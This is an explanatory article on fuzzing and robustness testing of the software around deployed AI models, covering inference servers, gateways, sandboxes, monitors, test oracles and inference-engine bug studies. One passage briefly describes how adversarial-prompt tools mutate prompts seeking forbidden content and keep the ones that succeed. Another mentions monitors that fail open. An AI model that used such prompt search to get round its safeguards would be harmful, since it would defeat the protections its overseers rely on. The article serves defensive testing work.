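# Fuzz and robustness testing of AI system interfaces, sandboxes, monitoring and logs

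## The parts of a deployed AI system and the basics of fuzzing

Fuzzing is a form of automated software testing. A program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, a lot of them malformed or absurd, runs another program on them and checks for failures. Fuzzing began in the late 1980s with tests of small Unix tools, and engineers have since used it to test browsers, file parsers, network protocols and operating systems.

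AI systems are a more recent target of fuzzing. A trained model is a large file of numbers that cannot answer questions by itself. Other programs have to accept a question over a network, run the model on it, carry out the actions specified in the reply, check those actions and record them. Like other software, these programs can crash, hang, or return a wrong result while appearing to succeed. Improving the model does not fix these faults.

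### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant why a test suite fails. The text goes first to the application, which in this case is a harness, the program that runs an agent by calling the model, executing the model's tool calls and writing the record. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and posts it as JSON (a text format for structured data) to the model's API, the interface through which other programs call the model. It reads the answer as a stream of events, runs any tool call in a sandbox and sends the output back to the model. It repeats this, sometimes dozens of times, until the model produces a final message.

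The developer's own text can cause problems if it contains a null byte, half of a two-part character or a 50-megabyte log file pasted in whole. The prompt also grows as the agent works, so a long series of small requests can produce an oversized one. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens (units of text) that a model can use in one call, input and output together.

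Many companies route requests from an application to one or more model providers through software called a gateway. The gateway receives an HTTP request with credentials, headers and a JSON body. The request may lack a required field, give a numerical setting as the text "0.7", or set an output limit of −1. If the provider uses a different format, a translator, often part of the gateway, rewrites the request, but some fields have no counterpart in that format. If the provider stalls, the gateway may give up and retry, leaving two copies of the same request running.

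The inference server (commonly vLLM or SGLang) runs the model. It receives the prompt and settings, such as a schema the answer must follow, and processes many users' requests together to keep expensive graphics processors busy. It also keeps a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for text already processed, and reuses these results when a later prompt begins the same way. The server's state therefore differs from one request to the next. A request may arrive when memory is full, or its sender may disconnect halfway through the answer, and the server then has to clean up.

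The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the server picks one, and the process repeats. The resulting text is another untrusted input to the programs that read it. A tool call may break off because the output reached its length limit, name a tool that does not exist, or give a file path where the tool requires a number.

At this point nothing has happened outside the server. OpenAI notes in its account of the shell tool for its Responses API that a model on its own can only propose a shell command. An orchestrating program has to run the command and return the output. That program may be the developer's harness or, for tools that OpenAI hosts, the API itself. Other calls go to tool servers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data sources. A tool server receives a tool name and arguments,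 and the harness receives whatever comes back, which may be a 200-megabyte result, an error message with a success code, or nothing.

In the developer's case, the command runs the test suite inside a sandbox, a restricted environment for code that a model wrote or chose. The sandbox receives a command, some files, and then every request the running code makes to the operating system. The code may loop forever, fill the disk, or start a background process that keeps running after the time limit.

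A monitor reads the agent's actions and flags or blocks suspicious ones. It can receive a transcript too long for it to process, or receive a command only after it has run. If the monitor breaks, the system must either fail open, letting the action proceed, or fail closed, stopping it. The last part, the log, records events from all the other parts. These events can arrive out of order, contain line breaks that look like the start of a new entry, or be lost because the disk is full. Lost events are hard to notice because the log may show no sign of the gap. Actual deployments leave out some of these parts and merge others.

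### Line noise and Unix

In the early fall of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), the storm put noise on the line, which reached the computer as stray characters. Miller was surprised that these characters crashed programs, including widely used basic utilities.

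Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed up the accident with an experiment, described in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* and published in a journal the following year. They wrote a program named fuzz that generates random characters, and another, ptyjig, that feeds them to interactive programs such as text editors, which expect a terminal. They tested 88 utilities on various versions of Unix. Most utilities received streams of 1,000 to 100,000 bytes, some containing only printable characters and others also containing control characters and null bytes. A program counted as crashed if it left a core dump (a snapshot of its memory when it crashed) and as hung if it looped indefinitely. They counted every other result as a pass, without checking whether the output was correct.

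On each of the six systems that they tested broadly, between 24% and 33% of the utilities crashed or hung. IBM's AIX 1.1, a commercially tested product, was about as susceptible as the others. Most of the failures occurred because programs ran past the end of an array or followed a null pointer. Two of the rarer causes matter for any system in which programs pass text to one another. Several utilities launched other utilities and gave them the raw input, so a carefully written program could still fail if it launched a careless one. And a version of the C shell crashed on the string `!o%8f` because its error-reporting code copied the unrecognized command into a message, then passed that message to a printing routine that treats a percent sign as the start of a formatting instruction.

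Miller has repeated the exercise several times. In *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Miller, Koski and colleagues found that the systems they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, and they could not crash any of the network services they tried. For *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021), Miller, Zhang and Heymann updated the old tools and ran them on current systems. According to a review on the software research site It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), 9 of 74 programs failed on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS. The causes were the same as before, and tools written in the newer language Rust did no better than those in C.

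### How fuzzers choose their inputs

Miller's original program generated its inputs from scratch. A generation-based fuzzer can do this at random or from a description of the format, which for a web API is usually a published schema. A mutation-based fuzzer alters valid inputs, called seeds. It might flip a bit, delete a block or repeat a field ten thousand times. Random bytes almost never form valid JSON, so a model API's first parser would reject nearly all of them, and the code behind the parser would go untested. Mutation or a schema is preferable because it can produce inputs that are valid enough to pass the parser but malformed enough to cause errors in the code behind it.

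Fuzzers also differ in how much information they have about the target. A black-box fuzzer has only inputs and responses. A greybox fuzzer also uses partial signals from inside the target to guide its choice of inputs, usually code coverage, which is a record of which parts of the program have run. A special compiler adds the code that records coverage, and when a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. Where coverage is unavailable, the fuzzer can use latency or cache events instead. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program and calculates the input it needs. If a bug sits behind a check that a 32-bit number equals one particular value, a random guess succeeds about once in four billion tries, while a solver can often work out the value from the condition. However, the analysis is slow, and on a large program it may take longer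 than the guessing it replaces. A commercial model API is largely a black box to anyone outside the company that runs it, but open-source inference servers can be tested with all three kinds of fuzzer.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) compares classic random testing with AFL++, a popular coverage-guided fuzzer. It covers ten Linux utilities, each in a human-written version and a version that AI agents wrote from the documentation. The two methods together exposed 17 crashes and 7 hangs. AFL++ found all the hangs and ten of the crashes, while only classic random input exposed the other seven crashes. Three of those seven were in `less`, a text viewer that AFL++ could not test because it needs a terminal, but AFL++ also missed the other four.

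One of the hangs shows how small a harmful input can be. In `grep` search patterns, a plus sign means repetition, and each additional consecutive plus sign can double the memory that the underlying GNU library needs. A pattern with 27 consecutive plus signs can need more than 100 gigabytes. This counted as a hang because `grep` ran past the ten-second limit, but it would have finished with enough time and memory.

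Coverage can show that the code for detecting bad data has run, but it may not show that the programmer forgot to write any. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) described this limitation well before coverage-guided fuzzers were common.

A fuzzer can also trigger errors that have no visible effect. In Miller's first study, a read through a null pointer stopped a program at once on a Sun 4, but on a VAX the program read whatever was at address zero and continued. Sanitizers are compiler additions that expose such errors by inserting checks on memory accesses or arithmetic, and they can stop the program at the first violation. They find errors only in code that some input reaches, so the AI agents that audited the new version of `less` for Shafique and colleagues read the source for suspicious operations and constructed inputs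 to reach them. Sanitizers then reported arithmetic overflows and out-of-bounds reads, and the debugging tool Valgrind found more than 200 uses of uninitialized memory. In an AI system, these tools suit compiled parts such as drivers and the numerical code of inference servers. They are less suited to a gateway written in Python, whose errors seldom involve memory corruption.

Security researchers also speak of fuzzing a model, because their tools search for adversarial prompts in much the way a greybox fuzzer searches for inputs. The tools take a prompt that aims to extract forbidden content, mutate its wording and keep the variants that work. A failure in this kind of test is an answer that the model should have refused to give, and all the software may have worked perfectly. When a tester fuzzes the software around the model, the content of the answer hardly matters, and a failure is a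 crashed server, a lost log entry or a reply that belongs to another user. The same text, such as a prompt of two million characters, could be used in either kind of test.

### Robustness, fault injection and the Ballista scale

Fuzzing is one way to do robustness testing. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defined robustness in its 1990 glossary of software terms as the extent to which a system or one of its parts can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Fuzzers mostly supply the invalid inputs. To test stressful conditions, such as a full disk, a dead network link or a dependency that responds late, testers use fault injection, which means causing the error deliberately and observing how the rest of the system handles it.

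In an early example, the 1995 Unix study by Miller and colleagues simulated a machine with no memory left to allocate and crashed almost half of the programs tested this way. Error-handling code seldom runs, so its bugs go unnoticed, and they can cause serious failures. According to a letter in ACM Queue, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, a study of production failures in distributed data systems, found that 92% of the catastrophic failures came from mishandling nonfatal errors that the software had explicitly signaled. One error handler that still had a comment noting unfinished work took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

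Ballista, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, pioneered the testing of APIs with invalid inputs and brought the term robustness testing into use. It called functions with awkward arguments, whereas Miller's group had sent streams of characters. Kropp and colleagues tested 233 functions of POSIX, the standard programming interface of Unix-like systems. These functions use only 20 data types among them, so the team wrote test values for each type instead of tests for each function. The integer values included 0, −1 and the largest possible integer, and the file handles included one for a file open for reading and one for a file already deleted. Ballista then tried combinations of these values, up to about 5,000 per function. The function `read` takes a file handle (13 values), a buffer (15) and a length (16), which makes 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. The test values had to include valid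 ones, because one properly handled error can hide another. On several systems, `write` returned normally whenever the length was zero, so an invalid buffer crashed it only when combined with a valid length.

On each of ten operating systems, 42% to 63% of the functions failed at least one test. The share of failing tests, averaged over functions, ranged from 10% on AIX to 23% on QNX. Three of the systems each had a function that could crash the whole machine. One missing check can cause hundreds of test combinations to fail, so these figures do not count bugs. They also do not predict how often the systems fail in normal use.

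The severity scale came from the same group's earlier benchmark of a handful of system calls. *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, by Koopman, Sung and colleagues, defined five classes whose initials spell CRASH. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Class | In an operating system | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole system crashes, or several tasks suffer | One request stops an inference server for all its users |
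| Restart | One task hangs until someone restarts it | A tool server accepts a call and never responds again |
| Abort | One task ends abnormally | A harness crashes on a half-finished tool call |
| Silent | A call with invalid input returns no error | A gateway drops a setting it cannot translate and reports success |
| Hindering | A call returns the wrong error code | A malformed request gets "server busy", so the client keeps retrying |

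The failure classes run from worst to mildest for a workstation user, but Koopman and colleagues did not regard that order as fixed. Designers of fault-tolerant systems typically assume that a broken part will stop quickly and visibly, and a silent failure violates that assumption. In their results, FTX, an operating system for high-availability computers, handled exceptional input substantially better than most, but it had silent failures, so QNX, with its large number of aborts, came out ahead by that measure.

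At one stage of development, for example, the AI-written `less` accepted eleven command-line options that did nothing. Shafique and colleagues report that the defect survived four rounds of auditing and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. An ignored option does not necessarily cause a crash or hang.

Ballista could not have found it either. Its standard for a correct response was "doesn't crash, doesn't hang". A test program can check that for almost any function with a query to the operating system and a timer. A tester has to know what the function should have returned to recognize a silent or hindering failure, and Kropp and colleagues saw no scalable way to determine this without detailed information about each function.

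## How a tester decides whether a response is valid

A test oracle is a rule or procedure for deciding whether an observed response is correct. William Howden introduced the term in a 1978 paper on program testing. For many programs, an oracle is easy to define. To test a sorting routine, a tester checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) dealt with programs whose output nobody can check in practice. For example, if a program calculates an unknown quantity, the tester has no known answer to compare with its output. Researchers call this difficulty the oracle problem. One partial remedy, which Weyuker named the pseudo-oracle, is a second program, written separately, that takes the same input. If the two outputs disagree, the tester investigates why.

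Ballista avoided the problem by checking only for crashes and hangs. A tester looking for silent failures in AI software has to deal with it, and language models make it harder because they can give many acceptable answers. A coding assistant could explain a failing test suite in thousands of acceptable ways, so the tester cannot compare its response with one stored answer. To test the surrounding software, though, the tester only needs to know whether the explanation is the text the model would have produced if every program around it had worked.

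A model can produce different text for the same input even when users turn off the deliberate randomness, which makes it harder for a tester to decide whether a response is valid. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a server picks among likely tokens. At temperature zero, the server always takes the most probable token, a method known as greedy decoding.

### Why the same request can give different text

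In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen model produced 80 different responses when it received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common response appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

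The cause is rounding. Running a language model involves many long sums, and computers store floating-point numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Identical requests can produce different outputs mainly because the server processes requests together in batches, and the batch size varies. The server's kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the graphics processor) split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting differences spread through the model's layers and from one token to the next. Many engineers had blamed parallel hardware, whose cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed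 that this explanation is mostly wrong for inference. A graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time. A server that received exactly the same traffic twice could produce the same output twice, but no user controls what the other users send.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured five models on three sets of problems and found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only positions before the first difference. A single changed token can alter everything that follows, because the model is then continuing a different text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 grade-school math problems. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that at temperatures above zero, numerical noise has a negligible effect on token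 probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Reusing the KV cache between requests can also change a model's output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment that ran 80 multi-step tool-use tasks on ten combinations of engine, model and number format, sending requests one at a time so that none shared a batch. When the server did not reuse its cache between requests, repeated runs matched in every token and every log-probability. Turning reuse on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the combination. The likely reason is again the order of additions, since a server that reads stored results processes fewer tokens at once, but the experiment did not trace this inside the kernels.

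Engineers can remove the batching effect with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but generation was slower. A test workload that took 26 seconds on standard vLLM took 42 seconds on the faster of Thinking Machines Lab's two deterministic versions. Xin and colleagues later found that the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang had 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard latency per output token, while their own system had 1.04 to 1.17 times.

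vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page that describes the feature as beta, lists debugging the inference framework among its uses. A tester gains a lot from it, because any difference between two runs then needs an explanation. The drawback is that a server in this mode runs different kernels from the ones customers use, so a fault in the fast kernels may never show up.

### Oracles for a single response

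The weakest oracle, used in the early Unix studies, requires only that the program not crash or hang. It takes little enough compute to apply to millions of inputs. A legitimate answer from an inference server can take minutes, so a limit on total time causes false alarms. It is better to limit the wait for the first token and the gaps between tokens. The tester should also send an ordinary request after each malformed one, in case the server answers the bad request and fails on the next. A wrong answer that arrives on time still passes the crash-and-hang check. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), which examined bugs in five engines, concluded that crash checks are not enough and identified five factors that help in judging variable output.

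The status code is a slightly stronger oracle. Web servers mark each reply with a three-digit number. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean a fault in the request, and those in the 500s mean a fault in the server. If a malformed request gets a 500, it has probably reached a part of the program that was not written to handle it. Status codes also expose some hindering failures, in which the server returns the wrong error code. They are less useful for streamed answers, because the server sends the code before it generates the text, so a response that fails halfway through still carries a 200. The code can also be wrong. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that in llama.cpp, a popular inference engine, the call for erasing the cache returned success but left the cached data in place. This was discovered only because the server also reports how many prompt tokens it took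 from the cache.

A reply conforms to a schema if it has the required fields and each holds the right type of value. Checking for this catches cut-off JSON, a missing field or a number where text belongs, but not a false value of the right type. In OpenAI's widely copied chat format, the arguments of a tool call are a text string that should contain JSON, so half an argument list passes unless the tester also parses the string. Empty optional fields pass too. In the caching experiment, vLLM 0.11.0 left the count of cached tokens empty on the endpoint under test, while its log showed that the cache was supplying 87% to 99% of what it could. Anyone relying on the replies alone would have concluded that caching was off.

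A streamed reply arrives as a series of events, and the series can be invalid even if every event satisfies the schema. To check the order, a tester writes down the permitted sequences and compares each stream with them: one opening event, then pieces of text or tool calls that belong to an item already open, then one closing event and nothing after it. This check catches a stream that stops without a closing event, or a piece of a tool call that arrives after the call has ended. If the last event repeats the full text, the tester can also join the earlier pieces and compare the result with it to find any that are missing. These checks don't detect text meant for another user.

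### Oracles that compare runs

A tester needs something to compare a response with to recognize a well-formed wrong answer. A metamorphic relation provides a comparison by stating how a known change to the input should change the output. For example, with greedy decoding, a request limited to 50 tokens should return the first 50 tokens of the same request limited to 100. Asking for extra log-probabilities should not alter the text. In the caching experiment, requesting the top five candidates instead of the top one left the text unchanged and altered only the last bits of the reported log-probabilities. Rewording the prompt is a poor choice of input change because the model itself may respond differently to the new wording.

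The relations that matter most for inference servers require the output to stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) states that how a server batches requests, divides up prompts and manages its cache should affect performance but not results. *CoRun* (2026) formalizes a guarantee that a request's tokens do not depend on which other requests run alongside it, its position in the batch or the order in which requests arrive.

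LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a test suite that works this way. It runs one prompt at several batch sizes, mixes short and long prompts, and batches prompts that share beginnings of various lengths. Across 50 trials, SGLang's ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs in one test, while its deterministic mode produced the same output every time within each test. A broken relation is therefore weak evidence of a bug on an ordinary server.

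A satisfied relation can be weak evidence too. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found that batching had no effect on a small Qwen model with 512-token texts. At 384 tokens, it changed the gap between the two leading candidate tokens at about 54% of positions for batches of 8 and 16, and at none for batches of 32. A tester who tried only 512 tokens would have missed the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also ran every text alone twice before running it in a batch. Without that control, a difference between the solo and batched runs might have come from something other than batching.

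Metamorphic relations do not expose faults that affect both runs equally. If a gateway always discards the temperature setting, every relation that holds temperature constant will pass. Differential testing, which sends the same request to another implementation, could reveal the loss. This is Weyuker's pseudo-oracle. Its two well-known weaknesses are that the tester still has to find out which implementation is wrong, and that two programs that share a library or a misreading of the documentation can make the same error.

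Rounding also makes validity harder to judge. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, studied two kernels that vLLM treats as interchangeable. Each reproduces its own results exactly, but the two never led to the same text on any of eight prompts at each of three model sizes. A tester who required equal outputs would flag every case, so testers usually allow a tolerance. To measure which faults a tolerance would miss, Chen injected known faults into a reference version of the calculation. Four of the five rounding, precision and ordering faults escaped every check in the suite. Those four changed values by at most one step of the number format, and a tolerance must be at least that large to allow for legitimate differences. Feeding the two kernels different data, by contrast, changed values by tens of thousands of steps.

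On this evidence, a tolerance catches gross errors, but no threshold would have separated the small ones from noise. Chen removed the legitimate differences between these kernels by restricting their scaling factors to powers of two. The two kernels then matched exactly on every prompt, so the tester could require equality. The restriction caused little measured loss in the model's accuracy at predicting text.

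The strongest check for silent corruption is a clean replay, in which the tester resets the server, sends the suspicious request again with nothing else running, and compares the two outputs. The model, software and settings are the same, so most legitimate differences between implementations disappear. Any large difference that remains points to something that happened on the busy server, such as one user's cached data ending up in another user's answer.

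The replay has to start from the right state, including the state of the cache. The caching experiment restored the cache before each run. Cached answers then matched earlier cached answers exactly, and recomputed answers matched earlier recomputed ones, but the two kinds differed on 2 of 100 math problems with 16-bit weights and on 43 of 100 with weights compressed to about four bits. A replay from an empty cache can therefore differ from the original response even when the original was correct. Restarting the server process is a safer way to reset the cache than a call that is supposed to erase it.

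Replay also misses any fault that happens every time. A server that always ignores the output limit will ignore it again in the replay, whereas the 50-token relation would expose the fault. Testers therefore combine oracles. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a greybox fuzzer for inference servers. GRIEF runs lightweight checks after every test and replays only the suspicious cases.

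### The log-probability rule

When a replay differs from the original, GRIEF has to separate a rounding difference from a fault. It replays the request with greedy decoding and asks the server for log-probabilities. Call the original tokens y, the replayed tokens y′, and the replay's log-probability for a token L. The rule then has three steps:

1. Find p, the first position at which y and y′ differ. If there is none, dismiss the case.
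2. Compute Δ = L(y′ₚ) − L(yₚ), the advantage of the replay's token over the original token.
3. If yₚ is among the replay's top N tokens and Δ is below a tolerance ε, treat the difference as benign. Otherwise report a suspected fault.

The comparison is fair because the two texts are identical up to position p, so the model chose both tokens after the same words. If the two candidates were almost tied, rounding could have determined which one it chose.

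For example, suppose ε is 0.1, N is 5, and the replay's token has a log-probability of −0.69, a probability of about 50%. If the original token has −0.71, or about 49%, then Δ is 0.02 and the difference is benign. If the original token has −6.0, or about 0.25%, then Δ is 5.31. The replay's token is then about 200 times as probable, rounding is a very unlikely explanation, and the difference counts as a suspected fault.

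Zhao and colleagues leave N and ε as parameters, and a poor choice of either causes false alarms. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how far batching shifted the gap between the two leading candidates in a small model. They measured the gap in logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, which equals the gap in log-probabilities. The 99.9th percentile of the shift was 0.000055 in 32-bit arithmetic, 0.047 in the 16-bit format float16 and 0.375 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format common on inference servers. An ε of 0.1 would be larger than necessary for float16 but too small for bfloat16.

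Compressed weights have a similar effect. In the caching experiment's four-bit runs, 46 of the 65 first token changes occurred where the recomputed run had a gap of 0.1 or more between its two leading candidates. With ε at 0.1, the rule would have reported all 46 as suspected faults, though they came only from the ordinary effects of caching. It is safest to measure ε on healthy runs of the same model, number format and hardware.

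The choice of N matters less for most models. In four of the five models Chu and colleagues tested, the alternative token was always among the top three. In the fifth, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about 10% of the alternatives fell outside the top 50, so a top-N test would have misjudged them.

Even with good values, the rule misses some faults. Corrupted data may shift the probabilities without changing any token, so the case ends at step 1. Corruption may also change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, which looks exactly like the effect of rounding. And because the rule examines only the first difference, a harmless near-tie at token 40 can hide corruption at token 60. GRIEF can partly make up for this by checking the server's record of cache events for data in the wrong place, if the engine provides one.

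*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that scores every token in the original answer, including those after the first difference. The tester feeds the prompt and the whole answer into a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, then measures how far each original token falls behind the one the trusted copy would have chosen. At temperature zero this score is again Δ. At higher temperatures the original run and the trusted copy share a random seed, so the random part of the choice is the same for both. The tester averages the scores over many tokens and sets the threshold using runs known to be honest.

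Karvonen and colleagues could tell a four-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Averaging over tokens suits persistent faults, such as the wrong weights or temperature, but a single corrupted token in a long answer barely changes the average. Karvonen and colleagues also describe scores that give more weight to rare, large deviations. The method becomes less sensitive as the range of acceptable hardware widens. When the honest runs of one model came from two types of graphics processor, the method had trouble telling a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

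### Valid responses to invalid requests

Many of a fuzzer's requests are invalid, and the tester has no correct answer text to compare for those. The valid response to an invalid request is a quick, specific rejection that has no lasting effect on the server or other users.

The tester can measure each part of this definition. The rejection should come before the request uses time on the graphics processor, since a server can detect an output limit of −1 without running a model. It should carry a status code in the 400s and name the field and the problem, so that the client can correct the request instead of resending it unchanged. To check for lasting effects, the tester records memory use and the answer to a reference request beforehand, sends ordinary requests alongside the bad one, and compares everything afterwards. GRIEF, for example, routinely checks whether the server has recovered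 the cache space that a test used.

Some servers repair an invalid request without reporting the change, instead of rejecting it or failing. A server might drop an unsupported field, reduce a temperature of 3 to the highest permitted value, or read the text "0.7" as a number, and then return a normal answer. Engineers disagree about whether this is acceptable.

The case for repair goes back at least to Jon Postel's 1980 specification of TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses, in which he told implementers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Model providers keep adding fields to their APIs, and a gateway that drops unfamiliar fields can let an application switch providers without a rewrite. Some fields are only hints or labels, such as a tag for billing reports, and few users would want an outage over one.

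The case against silently dropping a setting is that the caller cannot tell it has happened. If the server drops a random seed, an experiment that looks repeatable is not. If it drops an output limit, the bill grows, and if it drops a schema, some other program fails later, far from the cause. The Internet Architecture Board warned in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023) that, over time, implementations come to depend on errors that others tolerate, and those errors become part of the protocol in practice. Xin and colleagues were strict on a related question, and their engine stops with an error if a condition for their chosen kernels does not hold. Running a different kernel would have let the engine keep answering, but it could also have broken the guarantee of identical output without anyone noticing.

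Much of the disagreement is about servers repairing requests without telling the caller. A server can keep most of the convenience of repair if its reply lists the fields it dropped, or if it rejects unsupported fields unless the caller has asked it to drop them. The type of repair also matters, because reading the string "0.7" as the number 0.7 preserves what the caller evidently meant, while dropping a schema ignores an instruction. It seems reasonable to count a silent repair as a fault when the documentation does not mention it and the field affects the output, the cost or a safety check.

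A tester has to look for these repairs deliberately, because the status code and the schema will both look fine. If a field has a visible effect, the tester can check for it, for instance by setting an output limit of five tokens and counting the tokens returned. If a field has no visible effect, the tester can put a dummy provider behind the gateway and record what the gateway sends.

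## What bug reports show about how these systems fail

Testers can choose better inputs and oracles if they know which faults people have already run into. Much of the software around a model is open source, and its users report problems on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Each report, called an issue, contains a description, often a discussion, and sometimes a link to the change that fixed the problem. Researchers collect these issues, discard those that don't describe a real fault, and sort the rest into categories. They usually develop the categories as they read, which is called open coding. Two people label the same issues separately to check that the categories are clear. Cohen's kappa measures how much their labels agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

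The studies below cover inference engines, MCP servers and, on a much smaller scale, gateways. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents and their harnesses. The isloss corpus of 125 issues covers translation between model APIs.

### Inference engines in 2024

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* studies bugs in five popular engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. On December 1, 2024, their repositories held 2,488 closed issues with the relevant bug labels. The researchers took a random sample from each engine, 958 issues in all, and removed feature requests, user mistakes and reports with too little information, which left 929 bugs. Two people labeled half of the bugs together to build the categories, then labeled the other half separately. Their agreement, measured by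 kappa, was 0.93 for symptoms and 0.87 for root causes.

A few bugs had more than one symptom, so the counts below add up to 932. The right-hand column leaves out bugs that appeared while someone was installing an engine or converting a model to the engine's format.

| Symptom | All bugs | Bugs while running or serving a model |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 (65%) | 363 (55%) |
| Unexpected output | 122 (13%) | 121 (18%) |
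| Feature failure | 107 (11%) | 93 (14%) |
| Abnormal performance | 53 (6%) | 53 (8%) |
| Hang | 35 (4%) | 30 (5%) |
| Silent error | 12 (1%) | 4 (0.6%) |

The right-hand column matters more to someone fuzzing a running server. Crashes and hangs make up 59% of it, so a tester using Ballista's standard would have missed the other 41%. The pooled percentages give the smaller projects extra weight, because vLLM had almost half of the labeled issues but less than a third of the sample. This probably makes little difference, since the mix of symptoms was very similar across the engines.

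In 102 cases, the unexpected output was wrong text. The researchers asked what had made users think it was wrong, and found five signs:

- **Garbled characters** (37 bugs).
- **Incoherence** (20 bugs), where the text had no meaning.
- **Inconsistency** (17 bugs), where the text changed with the optimization or the environment although the user had turned randomness off. Rounding can cause this too, but in one vLLM case the cause was a mistake in the code that tells the model where each token stands in the text.
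- **Abnormal length** (15 bugs), including output that never stopped.
- **Repetition** (13 bugs). One DeepSpeed user got the letter "e" over and over.

A short program can check for garbled characters, abnormal length and repetition, which together account for 65 of the 102 bugs. Judging incoherence requires a person or another model, and detecting inconsistency requires a second run. The researchers tried the list on llama.cpp by automatically generating combinations of settings and checking for crashes and the five signs. They found two bugs, which the developers fixed. One gave output of the wrong length under the `-n` option, which limits the number of tokens, and the other caused a crash under the `-ctv` option.

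They also identified 28 root causes. Errors in the engine's own functions, such as a wrongly implemented algorithm, accounted for 41% of the cause labels, incompatible hardware or software for 29%, and configuration for 23%. Input and output handling accounted for only 4%, and faulty parsing of requests caused ten bugs. In one of them, a malformed `system_prompt` setting made llama.cpp hang without a warning.

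At least among the faults that people reported, valid requests in unusual combinations caused more failures than malformed ones. Malformed input accounted for only ten bugs, while 105 came from individual settings or combinations of them and 39 from running several jobs at once. vLLM crashed on requests that asked for output in a particular format. llama.cpp kept a running value for one of its sampling methods in a variable that all workers shared, so simultaneous requests interfered with one another. TensorRT-LLM failed when requests with and without sampling settings arrived together.

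These figures describe the software of 2024, and SGLang was not among the five engines. Liu, Zhong, Bi and their co-authors published a longer version in a software engineering journal in January 2026. It keeps the six symptoms and 28 root causes and adds questions about how much effort the fixes took, how developers made them and how the bugs changed over time.

### Why only 1% of the reported bugs are silent errors

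The 1% figure for silent errors covers only internal faults that the engine did not detect. In eight of the twelve cases, a conversion tool wrote a complete-looking but incorrect model file without a warning. The other four were hidden defects in the code, such as two branches of a condition that did the same thing. If an engine returned the wrong text with no error message, the researchers counted it as unexpected output. Most of the unexpected-output bugs raised no error, and including them would bring the share of silent failures to about 14%.

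The larger problem is reporting bias. A fault enters this kind of dataset only if someone notices it, blames the engine rather than the model, and reports it publicly, and a maintainer then labels the report as a bug and closes it. Crashes are easily noticed and attributed to the engine because they stop the user's work and leave a trace of where they happened. Users may blame a slightly wrong answer on a mediocre model, and those on a hosted service may not know which engine it runs.

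The dataset has 12 silent errors and 920 other symptoms, so silent errors make up about 1% of it. If the other faults were 20 times as likely as silent errors to end up in the dataset, the 12 would stand for 240, and the true share would be 240 out of 1,160, or about 21%. If they were 77 times as likely, silent errors would make up about half of all bugs. Nobody has measured the real ratio, so the 1% cannot serve as an estimate of how common silent errors are. It is also a share of bugs, not failures, so a bug that stopped one person from installing an engine counts the same as a bug that corrupts one reply in a thousand on a busy service.

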